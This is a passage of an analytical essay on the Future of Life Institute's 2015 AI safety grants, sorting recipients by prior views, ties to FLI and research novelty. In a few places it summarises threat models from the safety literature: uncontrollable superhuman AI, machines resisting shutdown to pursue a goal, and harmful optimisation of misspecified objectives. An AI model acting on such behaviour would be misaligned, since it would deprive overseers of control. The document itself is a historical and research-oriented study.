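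The case for placing the last three here is weaker, because all of them were doctoral students and could be taken for ordinary academic beginners. Christiano worked on algorithms and learning theory at Berkeley and had won awards for his papers. His biography in the booklet also mentions that he blogged about AI and philanthropy. Steinhardt's biography covers machine learning, programming contests and Ultimate Frisbee, and doesn't mention AI risk. He belongs in this group only because of his grant, which went to a summer program for gifted high school students that Open Philanthropy described as run by Salamon's center. He proposed to teach the students about AI and choosing careers, with safety research as "a primary consideration".

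Evans, a philosophy student at MIT, had worked on probabilistic programming and statistical models of human thought. He asked for money to develop algorithms that could learn what people want from their poor or inconsistent choices, and to investigate whether an AI system could learn "the entirety of human values" in this way. His earlier work alone would not put him in this group, but the project, his Oxford affiliation and his invitation to Puerto Rico do.

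Open Philanthropy, counting on a different basis, classed eight grants as within the effective altruism community, which suggests that ten is roughly right for this group.

### The Oxford-Cambridge center

Nearly 60% of the AI-risk community's money went to one award, Bostrom's. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, his proposal was for a joint center that would develop AI policies for governments and industry leaders, with a focus on the long term. The applicants argued that policy had often come only after powerful technologies such as nuclear fission arrived, which had created catastrophic risks. They said safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so people had to develop them before such machines became feasible.

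In its call, the Future of Life Institute asked centers to map out possible policies, from industry guidelines to global regulation, and to judge them by criteria such as whether anyone could verify compliance and whether they would stifle desirable technology. Most of the work was to go into judging the policies, including detailed forecasts of how AI would develop under each one. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. The award was worth about a year and a half of the Oxford institute's budget, although Oxford had to share it with Cambridge.

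FLI gave the center $1.5 million, the top of the range in the call, while urging finalists for project grants to ask for as little as possible. It also told center applicants to expect significant comments on their first-round proposals, but told project applicants that they would generally get none.

The center grant fits the reward account better than any other large award. The center's director had written the best-known book on the subject, and his institute had been working on the problem for years. Hardly anyone else had the experience to run a center on policy for superhuman AI in 2015, so the award doesn't prove favoritism. But a funder whose main goal was to bring new people into the field could have left out the center category and funded about ten more average-sized projects.

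### The other seven

| Recipient | Project | Institution | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendell Wallach | Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines | Yale | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff | Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control | University of Denver | $136,918 |
| Peter Asaro | Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents: A Systematic Approach to Developing AI & Robot Policy | The New School | $116,974 |
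| Long Ouyang | Democratizing Programming: Synthesizing Valid Programs with Recursive Bayesian Inference | Theiss Research | $99,750 |
| Seth Herd | Stability of Neuromorphic Motivational Systems | University of Colorado | $98,400 |
| Michael Webb | Optimal Transition to the AI Economy | Stanford University | $76,318 |
| Ramana Kumar | Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning | University of Cambridge | $36,750 |

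Wallach, Roff and Asaro had all worked on the ethics of autonomous machines before FLI was founded or soon after. Wallach wrote *Moral Machines* (2009) with Colin Allen, an early survey of attempts to teach robots right from wrong, and his book about keeping technology under control was due out in June 2015. FLI paid him to hold three workshops for experts from different fields, and he planned to follow them with a special report and two public symposia.

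Roff studied the ethics of war, including cyber warfare and lethal autonomous weapons. Her project was about what "meaningful human control" of such weapons should mean, and it included a public database of weapons that were already partly autonomous. She wrote that the problem was "not a problem for the distant future". Asaro had co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. He proposed a book on who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm.

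These three were clearly concerned about AI before the grants, but mostly about machines that existed or soon would. In funding them, FLI rewarded people who already thought AI needed restraint but had not come to that view through Bostrom or MIRI. If they count as having an established record, as the ten winners in the AI-risk community do, then 13 of the 37 winners had one, and those 13 received 44% of the money.

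Kumar is a borderline case because of his subject, AI systems that may rewrite themselves only when they can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also act on proofs, so the old one must be able to prove that whatever the new one proves is true. This is difficult because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent proof system of sufficient strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent one could prove any action safe. Other researchers had worked out partial solutions on paper, and Kumar proposed to build simple agents that used them.

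Fallenstein was working on the same problem at MIRI and published a paper with Kumar in 2015 on making proof software reason about itself. Kumar used tools from mainstream computer science on a problem that came from MIRI, so he could reasonably fit in either of the larger groups.

FLI also funded a critic of this approach. Steunebrink, of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, argued that formal proofs depend on idealized assumptions and run into the same obstacle of self-trust. He proposed to study machines that make small, reversible changes to themselves and keep the ones that work in practice. He came to the subject from an academic laboratory, but his proposal was as concerned with machines that surpass people as anything from MIRI. So the reviewers did not insist on MIRI's way of thinking about long-term risk.

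The other three projects had little in common. Webb, an economist, studied the problem that automation may call for more redistribution, but the taxes that fund redistribution discourage the effort behind further progress. Herd used a model of the brain's motivation system to test whether an AI system's goals would drift as it learned. He was concerned about machines that might overtake human intelligence, so his subject was close to the AI-risk community's. Ouyang wanted program-writing software to infer what a user means from a few examples, as a helpful person would. He could easily count as a computer scientist.

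### How much depends on the sorting

The shares depend a good deal on how a few people are counted, and more on how the center is. The first change below moves Russell and Kumar into the AI-risk community, and the second moves Christiano, Evans and Steinhardt out of it.

| Grouping | Computer scientists | AI-risk community | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Russell and Kumar join the AI-risk community | 46% | 43% | 11% |
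| Christiano, Evans and Steinhardt join the computer scientists | 57% | 32% | 11% |
| As above, without the center | 66% | 20% | 14% |
| Russell and Kumar move, without the center | 60% | 27% | 14% |
| Christiano, Evans and Steinhardt move, without the center | 73% | 13% | 14% |

Academic computer scientists received the most money in every version of the count, but their lead over the AI-risk community can shrink to three percentage points when the center is included. Without it, they received at least twice as much. The center also raises the AI-risk community's average award. The group's other nine awards averaged $112,889, about two-thirds of the computer scientists' average. FLI in effect ran two competitions, a large one in which academics won most of the money and another with a single award, which went to the best-known institute in the existing field. Who "mostly" benefited depends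 on whether both are counted.

### Winners with ties to FLI

The three largest awards all went to members of FLI's scientific advisory board. Bostrom received the grant for the center, and Russell and Rossi received the two largest project grants. These awards total $2,117,727, or 32% of all the money granted. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* named Bostrom as a board member in January 2015, along with Musk, who soon became the main donor. According to Galef, Rossi joined that month, as applications were opening.

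Tallinn co-founded CSER with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and Rees also sat on FLI's advisory board. Tegmark, FLI's president, had been on CSER's advisory board since at least May 2014. Tallinn also donated to the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and Baum's institute.

The 14 winners who had attended the Puerto Rico conference received 53% of all the money, or 40% of the remainder excluding the center's grant. Six of the ten winners from the AI-risk community had attended.

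FLI did not publish a rule on conflicts of interest in either the call or the FAQ. It promised confidential peer review like that of the major US science agencies, which bar reviewers from judging proposals in which they have a stake, so the panel may have followed a similar rule without announcing it. FLI kept the reviewers' names secret, which is normal, and described the first-round reviewers as mostly professors, with some experts from industry. Nothing in the published record indicates that Bostrom, Russell or Rossi took part in the decisions.

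FLI said it would invite no more than one full proposal from each lead researcher or "closely associated group of applicants", a rule that might have limited awards to insiders. Yet two people at MIRI won grants, as did the Center for Applied Rationality and, separately, its summer program. FLI apparently took "closely associated group" to mean a research team, not an organization.

Much of this has an innocent explanation. FLI had chosen its advisers because they were prominent and interested in the subject, and such people tend to write strong proposals. With so few specialists in 2015, a panel that excluded everyone with a connection to FLI would have turned away many of the best-qualified applicants. But FLI's disclosure was weaker than that of Open Philanthropy, which published its staff's ties to applicants, including a shared house. When FLI announced the awards, it quoted Rossi's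 praise for the program and identified her as a conference president and a grant winner, but did not mention that she was also an FLI adviser.

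## What the computer scientists had said about AI risk before they applied

First-round applications were due on 1 March 2015. By then Stuart Russell had warned in print that AI might end human history. He is the only one of the 20 academic computer scientists who won grants with a clear statement of that kind by that date. Thomas Dietterich had said publicly that ordinary failures and cyber attacks were the more realistic danger. Bart Selman had co-chaired a study of AI's long-term future whose members mostly doubted the extreme scenarios. For the other 17, the available evidence is mainly whether they signed FLI's open letter, attended its conference or served on Selman's panel.

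The table below includes only statements made before the deadline, because later ones might have been influenced by the grant or by wanting one. Long-term concern means worry about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Near-term concern means worry about the reliability, security or ethics of systems that exist now or soon will. "Panel member only" marks people who served on the study but have no known statement of their own. "Not searched" means that the person's earlier papers, talks and interviews have not yet been checked, so they may contain relevant statements.

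| Recipient | Long-term concern stated | Near-term safety concern stated | Open letter signed | Puerto Rico attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Yes, 2014 | Yes, 2014 | Yes | Yes |
| Francesca Rossi | Not searched | Not searched | Yes | Yes |
| Percy Liang | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Stefano Ermon | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
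| Vincent Conitzer | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Thomas Dietterich | Thought it less realistic | Yes, early 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| David Parkes | Panel member only | Not searched | Yes | Yes |
| Andre Platzer | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Manuela Veloso | Panel member only | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Daniel Weld | Not searched | Not searched | Yes | No |
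| Michael Wellman | Panel member only | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Bas Steunebrink | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Brian Ziebart | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Michael Wooldridge | Not searched | Not searched | Yes | No |
| Fuxin Li | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Alex Aiken | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
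| Benjamin Rubinstein | Not searched | Not searched | Not on early list | No |
| Moshe Vardi | Not searched | Not searched | Yes | No |
| Adrian Weller | Not searched | Not searched | Yes | Yes |
| Bart Selman | Discussed, own view unclear | Not searched | Yes | Yes |

A search that found no statement about AI risk would not prove that a researcher had never made one. The booklet that the Future of Life Institute prepared for the Puerto Rico conference has biographies of all six computer scientists who attended, and none mentions any worry about AI. Russell's covers his textbook, his prizes and his work for the United Nations on a seismic network for verifying a nuclear treaty, but leaves out the warning about uncontrollable machines that he had published eight months before.

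### Russell's warnings in 2014

Russell wrote about AI risk before FLI had held a conference or had any grant money to offer. In May 2014 he, Stephen Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a short article for The Independent. The film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine intelligence, had just come out, and they warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake.

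They sorted the dangers by how soon each might arise. Armies were already considering weapons that could choose their own targets. In the medium term, AI might bring both great wealth and economic disorder. Further ahead, they knew of no physical law that would stop a machine from computing better than a human brain, and a machine with superhuman intelligence might repeatedly improve its own design. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all". They also complained that little serious research on these questions went on outside four non-profits: CSER, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and FLI itself.

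With four authors, nobody can tell which sentences Russell wrote. *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), which he wrote alone that November, is better evidence. It was his reply to a discussion called "the myth of AI" on Edge, a website where scientists and writers debate. He described the danger in terms of optimization. Suppose a system chooses values for *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them. The system will often push the other variables to extremes, and if people care about one of those, the result may be very bad for them.

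Suppose a program runs a factory and its owner has told it to maximize output. The program controls how fast the machines run and how much waste goes into the river. If dumping more waste lets the machines run even slightly faster, the plan that maximizes output is to dump as much as physically possible. The owner left the fish out of the objective, so no amount of harm to them outweighs even a small gain in output. The word "often" matters in Russell's claim because a variable with no connection to output would stay where it was.

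This argument applies even to machines that are not superhuman, but a weak program with a badly chosen objective does limited damage. Russell linked the scale of the harm to the system's ability. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute quoted, he wrote that a highly capable decision maker, especially one connected through the internet to the world's information and infrastructure, could have an "irreversible impact on humanity".

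Russell did not claim that this was likely. According to CSER's December 2014 summary, *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, he thought that many arguments for the danger had been refuted but that some stronger ones, including those of the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, had not. He thought a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility" that AI would destroy humanity was enough to justify work on the problem, even without proof. This is a low bar, and a skeptic could agree with Russell about the facts but disagree about how much research such a small chance deserves.

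He wanted the field to change its goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He expected researchers to need such alignment even for fairly unintelligent systems that worked among people. He thought government restrictions on basic AI research would be infeasible and misdirected.

A second piece on Edge, answering the website's 2015 question, is almost certainly Russell's too. Its author used the same example of Rutherford's mistake about nuclear energy as the research priorities document that Russell co-wrote, and added that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The author warned that machines more capable than humans, with values that don't match ours, might cause "species-ending problems". The author proposed inverse reinforcement learning as the remedy, in which a machine infers what a person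 wants by watching what they do.

On 3 January 2015 Russell gave one of the four opening talks in Puerto Rico, on the long-term future of AI. In his slides he developed the remedy further. The machine would start with a wide range of guesses about what people value and act cautiously until it had learned more. Researchers would work out how much people stood to lose, depending on how wrong the machine was about their values and how intelligent it was. He admitted that people are irrational and weak-willed and that values differ between cultures, but he pointed to the vast amount of evidence about how people behave and how others react.

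By the time applications opened on 22 January, Russell had therefore already diagnosed the problem, proposed a remedy and joined CSER's advisory board, so his concern cannot have come from the grant. On the first of the four questions, what a recipient had said beforehand, he is as clear a case as Bostrom of a grant rewarding views already held, although he came to the subject from mainstream academic computer science.

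### The 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future

Five of the 20 had taken part in an organized discussion of these questions six years before the grants. Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, recalled in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that he commissioned the discussion while he was president of AAAI. He chaired the panel with Selman. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Selman, Dietterich, David Parkes, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman.

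Membership is weaker evidence of a person's views than the panel's name might imply. Horvitz divided the panel into three teams, one on near-term opportunities and concerns, one on more speculative long-term outcomes, and one on legal and ethical questions, so a member may have spent the whole year on liability. AAAI had asked the panel to sort out the "myths and potential realities" behind anxieties about AI, and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines, or policies that would constrain autonomous systems. The association had not committed itself to the view that public fear of AI was justified.

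Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, described the panel's members as leading AI researchers. They reported that the panel was mostly skeptical about an intelligence explosion, which the research priorities document quoted, and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel suggested that experts tell the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explain why scientists were comfortable. The program for IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009) in Pasadena lists a one-hour session on the study on 15 July, with Horvitz and Selman moderating and panel members Dietterich and Parkes among the speakers.

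FLI's open letter cited this panel as a forerunner, an example of AI researchers taking the effects of their work seriously. That was fair, but it left out that the panel had wanted to reassure the public about the scenario that most worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Eight of the panel's 25 members, including both chairs, were among the letter's early signers, so doubting the extreme risk in 2009 evidently didn't keep people from supporting the letter in 2015.

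Some may have changed their minds. Speaking in Puerto Rico, Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had thought the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings had come from outside the field, and panel members had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally begun to work.

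Horvitz seems to have moved in the same direction. In 2014 he wrote the Stanford framing memo that the research priorities document quoted on the threat from superintelligence.

Selman's account weakens the case that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recruited mainstream researchers. FLI's *2015 a year in review* says that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the Puerto Rico conference. If Selman was right, many researchers' views had already shifted by the time they arrived, and better speech and image recognition had done more to shift them than any activist. FLI would then have been gathering people whom the technology had already unsettled. But Selman offered no survey, "a good fraction" is vague, and his audience had accepted invitations to a conference on the subject. Researchers can also feel uneasy about progress for years without doing any safety research,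 so FLI's claim and Selman's could both be roughly correct.

Selman's own view is also unclear from the slides. He was reporting the mood of others, and a speaker can answer the question "science or fiction?" without being worried. The table therefore lists him as having discussed long-term risk without clearly stating a concern about it.

### Nearer dangers: Dietterich, Weld and Vardi

Dietterich's position is much easier to establish. He served on the 2008–09 panel, became president of AAAI, signed the open letter in its first days and took part in the Puerto Rico session on law and ethics. He spoke to his university about ordinary failures before the deadline, so he counts as having a near-term concern, though the conference and the letter may have prompted those remarks.

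A statement Dietterich made in July 2015 fits the same view. It came after the awards, so it can't count as prior concern, but it shows what he thought the money was for. When the blog Etopia News asked him how the grants related to AAAI, the association he led, he welcomed them on its behalf, noted that many of the winners were members, and urged other funders to join in. His welcome is not surprising, since he had just won $200,000 himself.

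He also objected to an article on the technology site CNET, which he thought spread two misleading ideas. One was that machines are not yet as smart as people but someday soon will be, as if intelligence were a single quantity like temperature. Dietterich replied that intelligence has many dimensions. Computers already far outdo people on some, such as calculation, and lag far behind on others. He expected AI to overtake people on many more dimensions, though perhaps not all, through the gradual accumulation of research rather than by a machine suddenly waking up, as in films.

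The other idea Dietterich considered misleading was that people would lose control of AI systems mainly because the systems became more capable. He granted that this could happen in some scenarios and said that some of FLI's projects would study them. But any programmer knows that a simple bug can also make a computer uncontrollable. At present the user can usually regain control by pressing a key or restarting the machine. Engineers protecting computers from attackers may unintentionally remove that safeguard, because a machine that an intruder cannot shut down may also be hard for its owner to shut down.

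Dietterich's worry was a more ordinary version of the shutdown problem that concerned Bostrom and MIRI. He feared that engineers would make a machine too secure to stop, whereas they feared that a machine would resist being switched off because it was pursuing a goal. The practical research might overlap, but the beliefs behind it were quite different, and it is wrong to count Dietterich as a convert to the extreme view because FLI paid him.

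Two others probably belong with him in the near-term column, but their earlier writings still need to be checked. "The First Law of Robotics", a 1994 paper by Weld and Oren Etzioni, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot must not injure a human being. If the paper is what its title suggests, Weld was interested in machines that avoid doing harm two decades before FLI existed. His 2015 grant was for "Computational Ethics for Probabilistic Planning". Etzioni later sat on the AAAI panel and signed the open letter.

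Vardi had written essays on machines and jobs, and his grant paid for a conference on AI and the future of work. This looks like a reward for views he already held, since he was paid to continue a discussion he had already started. It is less clear whether the essays count as a safety concern, because losing a job to a machine that works as intended is a harm but not a failure of reliability or security. The research priorities document listed employment under short-term priorities, so Vardi's subject was eligible by FLI's own standard.

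Rossi is a weaker case of the same kind. When she signed the letter she was co-chair of AAAI's committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues, so she had taken on some responsibility for the subject before she applied. The table doesn't count the committee post because it is not a statement.

### What a signature on the open letter proves

The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter lists nine of the 20 among the early signers: Russell, Dietterich, Selman, Rossi, Wooldridge, Parkes, Weller, Vardi and Weld. The other 11 may have signed later, since the letter now has 11,251 signatures and the page lists only the prominent ones.

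Russell's signature adds no further evidence of his views, because he helped write the letter. According to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015), he drafted it and was the first to sign. Tegmark helped. The letter's hopeful passage, on how everything civilization offers is a product of human intelligence and how AI might magnify it, is almost word for word the one that Russell and Tegmark had published with Hawking and Wilczek in May 2014.

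The newspaper article had followed the hopeful passage with a warning that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history. The letter's drafters kept the hopeful passage but replaced the warning with a phrase about "avoiding potential pitfalls." FLI restored the warning in its call for proposals, eleven days after the letter came out. The signers had therefore endorsed only the hopeful half of Russell's argument. Some of them surely believed the warning too, but their signatures can't show which ones.

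The letter's mild wording makes a signature weak evidence that the signer feared human extinction, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that in January 2015 ten of every hundred AI professors feared extinction, and nine of those ten would sign the letter if asked. Suppose 54 of the other 90 would also sign because they wanted more reliable software. Only nine of the 63 signers, or one in seven, would then fear extinction, which is hardly more than the one in ten among all AI professors. If the drafters had kept the warning and only nine of the 90 unworried professors had been willing to sign, half of the signers would fear extinction, and a signature would be a much better guide to what someone believed.

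Signing was also easy. Gizmodo's writer on the letter said that hundreds of people, including him, had signed within days, and he linked to it so readers could sign too. The Future of Life Institute now checks signers' email addresses, filters out duplicates and has staff review the names. These checks help confirm that signatures are genuine, but they don't measure how strongly signers feel.

Still, by signing the letter, the nine at least showed that they were willing to be publicly associated with FLI, and some of their colleagues would have thought this eccentric in early 2015. An academic who signed could easily learn who was behind the letter. *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), the University of Washington's announcement that Weld had signed, described FLI as an organization seeking to reduce existential risks, with a current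 focus on human-level AI.

Musk announced his $10 million on 15 January, when the open letter was already public. FLI's page for the letter is dated 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* and could already point to coverage by the BBC and other news organizations. Anyone who signed between the 11th and the 14th therefore had no public grant program to respond to. Musk himself had signed by then.

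FLI's published list of signatories has no dates, but other sources show that Russell, Dietterich and Weld signed before the grant money was made public. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), posted on 11 January when just over 70 people had signed, named Russell and Dietterich among them. The University of Washington's announcement about Weld is dated 14 January.

Dating the remaining six signatures depends on a note in *AI Magazine*. When the magazine reprinted the Future of Life Institute's letter, its editor wrote that the earliest names appeared in the order people had signed. Weld comes last of the nine, so if the editor was right, all nine had signed by 14 January.

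The editor was probably only half right. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio come 11th to 13th on the list, but CSER did not mention them when it picked out the most impressive names on 11 January. They are the three best-known people in deep learning, so CSER would probably have named them if they had already signed. The first part of the list also looks sorted by standing, with AAAI presidents first, then company founders and heads of laboratories, then professors, then doctoral students. Musk and other businessmen come after the students, and the staff of MIRI are grouped together further down. After that the order becomes haphazard, as one would expect if people signed as they heard the news.

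Vardi is in the unsorted part of the list, a few names ahead of Weld, so he probably signed by the 14th. Selman, Rossi, Parkes and Weller are in the sorted part, but they probably signed early too, because all four were at the Puerto Rico conference when the letter was circulating. It is unclear when Wooldridge signed, since he was not at the conference and his place near the top may reflect his rank as head of Oxford's computer science department.

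The four conference guests, along with Russell and Dietterich, had also been in the same hotel as Musk, who spoke there on 4 January. They might have heard that he was thinking of giving money, though nothing published suggests that they did. Weld wasn't there, so the claim that an early signature can't have been a response to the donation is safer for him than for any of them.

The conference seems to have produced much of the early support. All 14 winners who attended, from every group, were early signers. Of the 23 who did not attend, only Wooldridge, Vardi and Weld were. Attending and signing are therefore not independent evidence about a person, because attending seems to have led most of these signers to sign. FLI invited the attendees, gave them three days of talks on the subject and then asked for their support.

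The nine computer scientists who signed early did not receive larger grants. They received about $165,000 each on average, and the other 11 received about $178,000. Signing may still have improved an applicant's chances, for instance if FLI's call reached people already on its list. Checking this would require the names of the roughly 300 applicants, which FLI has kept private.

### The count

Of the 20 academic computer scientists:

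- One, Russell, had clearly stated a long-term concern. Selman had discussed long-term risk without making his own view plain, and Dietterich had called nearer dangers more realistic. Parkes, Veloso and Wellman had served on the AAAI panel. The other 14 remain to be searched.
- Two, Russell and Dietterich, had stated a near-term concern. The other 18 remain to be searched, with Weld and Vardi the likeliest additions.
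- Nine were among the early signers of the open letter, three of them certainly before Musk's announcement.
- Six had attended the Puerto Rico conference.

Of the 14 computer scientists who had not been to Puerto Rico, Wooldridge, Vardi and Weld had signed the letter, and Veloso and Wellman had served on the AAAI panel. That leaves nine possible recruits with no known connection to AI risk before they applied: Aiken, Conitzer, Ermon, Li, Liang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Steunebrink and Ziebart. They received $1,557,044, or 23% of all the money FLI awarded.

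Steunebrink's place among the nine is doubtful because the idea of superintelligent machines was familiar at his laboratory, IDSIA, well before 2015, whatever he himself had said about it. According to FLI's conference booklet, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis there on theoretical models of such machines.

On present evidence, one of the 20 had voiced long-term concern before applying, and one had voiced only near-term concern. The other 18 can't yet be classified, and it wouldn't be fair to record any of them as having voiced neither kind of concern.

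## Whether the funded research was new for the people who did it

Eighteen of the 20 academic computer scientists can't be classified from their public statements. Their research is better evidence, since scientists who have never given an interview about AI risk still publish papers. Six of the 20 had projects different enough from one another for a useful comparison: Stuart Russell, Thomas Dietterich, Percy Liang, Vincent Conitzer, Manuela Veloso and Andre Platzer. FLI recommended $1,397,887 for the six, about 41% of what it recommended for all 20. Each of the six received at least $200,000, so they are a poor guide to the nine computer scientists who received less.

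In the table below, "new direction" means the researcher took up a subject outside their earlier work. "Adapted direction" means they applied existing methods or machines to a safety problem they had not tackled before. "Continuation" means the next stage of a project already under way.

| Recipient | Work before the grant | What the recipient proposed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platzer | Software for proving that moving machines are safe | Extending it to machines that use AI | Continuation |
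| Veloso | Mobile service robots | Robots that explain their decisions | Adapted direction |
| Dietterich | Machine learning, including tests of anomaly detection | Systems that act safely on inputs nobody planned for | Adapted direction |
| Liang | Language understanding and statistical learning | Systems that detect their own failures | Adapted direction |
| Conitzer | Game theory and social choice | Programs that make moral judgments | New direction |
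| Russell | Inferring goals from behavior, among much else | A cooperative version of the same idea | Adapted direction, begun before the grant |

The main evidence for what the money produced is the Future of Life Institute's list of papers from the grants. The list is very inclusive, and one entry is a technical report from 2013, two years before the program began. A paper's place on the list shows that somebody connected it with a grant, but not that the grant caused it.

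### Platzer's proofs

Platzer is the easiest case to judge. He had developed KeYmaera, a program for proving the safety of cyber-physical systems, such as computer-controlled cars and aircraft.

A car traveling at 20 meters per second whose brakes can slow it by 5 meters per second every second needs 40 meters to stop. Suppose its computer makes a decision every half second and can accelerate the car by 2 meters per second every second. If it accelerates for one half-second, the car covers 10.25 meters, reaches 21 meters per second and then needs another 44.1 meters to stop. A safe rule therefore lets the car accelerate at this speed only when at least 54.35 meters of road are clear. Engineers can test the rule at many speeds, but a proof covers every speed and braking force that meets the stated conditions.

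In the project summary that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2015, Platzer proposed to advance KeYmaera so that it could handle AI. The tool had already been used to analyze the safety of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, "albeit with non-negligible effort". He wanted to reduce that effort so that more engineers would do such analyses.

AI makes the proofs harder because a trained neural network can't be written as a one-line rule. The Stanford AI Lab describes how other researchers checked a network that gives advice when two aircraft approach each other. In one scenario, the network should have advised either holding course or turning weakly left. The researchers found a case where it gave different advice after 11 hours of searching on modest computers.

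The paper FLI lists for Platzer's grant is Nathan Fulton and Platzer's "A logic of proofs for differential dynamic logic." It works toward proof certificates, which are records of a proof that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust that a large, complicated prover is free of bugs. Fulton and Platzer presented it at a conference on 18 and 19 January 2016, less than five months after the grants began. Since conferences take time to review papers, the work was probably well advanced when the money arrived. FLI also credits Platzer with major contributions to KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera. The closest link to AI in the list is a talk Fulton gave on grant-supported work in April 2016, at a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safe AI for cyber-physical systems.

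FLI's grant to Platzer funded a continuation of his existing research, as he said in his proposal. It doesn't fit the relabelling account well, though, because that research was already about safety.

### Veloso's robots

Veloso built robots at Carnegie Mellon, including the CoBots, which move around and carry out tasks for people. She proposed that her team write software to search such robots' logs of what they had sensed and done, so that a robot could explain its actions when asked and people could correct it if necessary.

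FLI lists two papers, both from the summer of 2016. The first, by Stephanie Rosenthal and colleagues, is about "verbalization", or turning a robot's recorded experience into a narrative in ordinary language. The second, by Vittorio Perera and colleagues, is about generating and refining these narratives. How much detail a narrative should include depends on who is asking. A visitor might want to know only that the robot went from the elevator to an office in six minutes, while an engineer looking for a fault might want every corridor, speed and stop.

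This was an adapted direction, close to a continuation. The explanations were new, but Veloso used the same robots and drew on records they already produced. She didn't claim that the problem was new to the field, and her abstract mentions theorem provers and other older systems that could give the rules behind a conclusion.

The method's value for more advanced AI is harder to judge. Unlike a robot that follows an explicit plan, a deep network has no list of steps to describe, and a fluent account of its behavior could easily be wrong about the causes.

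### Dietterich and the unknown unknowns

Dietterich and Liang both worked on a weakness in the usual way of training a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will assign anything it encounters to one of the thousand. A car's vision system whose training included no sofas will label a sofa on the road as something else, perhaps with high confidence.

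Dietterich was interested in safety before FLI's program began, so the Puerto Rico conference and the letter cannot have first drawn him to the subject. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), eight months before the conference, he discussed the social implications of AI and ways to improve safety research.

He described his project as moving from "known unknowns", which a program can handle with probabilities, to "unknown unknowns", which its designers never thought of. His proposed system would first rule out unsafe actions, then choose the most useful of the rest. To do that, it must recognize when an input is strange.

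Dietterich's team first computed an anomaly score for each item using an existing algorithm called Isolation Forest, which makes random cuts in the data and counts how many it takes to separate each item from the others. Suppose the items are the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. A random cut between 1 and 100 has a 97% chance of falling between 4 and 100, so one cut is usually enough to isolate the 100. Isolating the 3 usually takes three or four cuts. Items that need few cuts get high scores. If a score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm and takes a safe action, such as slowing down and pulling over.

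Setting the threshold is the hard part because there are no labeled examples of things nobody anticipated. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), a profile that FLI later extended, describes the team's solution, which needs a large unlabeled sample from the real world and an estimate of how much of that sample is "alien", meaning of a kind not in the classifier's training data.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 objects and about 10% are alien, so 100 are alien and 900 familiar. The labeled training data show that 5% of familiar objects score above some threshold, or 45 of the 900. If 144 objects in the sample score above it, the other 99 must be alien. The threshold therefore catches 99 of the 100 aliens, even though nobody knows which objects they are. If the team overestimates the share of aliens, the calculated threshold will be lower, which causes more false alarms but still catches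 at least 99% of the aliens.

Dietterich said the method could find 99% of new objects "with high probability", and the team presented it at a major machine learning conference in 2018. Its main limitation is that the sample has to be representative, so a guarantee based on this year's roads does not cover objects that first appear on them next year.

Earlier experiments under the grant had shown why the team needed a new method. The team tested conformal prediction, in which a program gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate. It worked very well on familiar categories. But when the team added new categories, one of the underlying classifiers became more confident, as its training data grew, that the new objects belonged to familiar categories. A deep network trained on small photographs showed a similar effect when given pictures from the computer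 game NetHack.

Some of the first year went to older work. The team rebuilt its test problems for anomaly detection, partly in response to reviewers' comments on an earlier journal draft. The original test problems, and probably the draft, must have existed when the grant began or very soon afterward. The one paper listed for the first year, by Siddiqui and colleagues, is also about anomaly detection in general. It helps explain why the algorithms do well after only 500 to 2,000 examples, though the team could not yet explain why their performance then declined.

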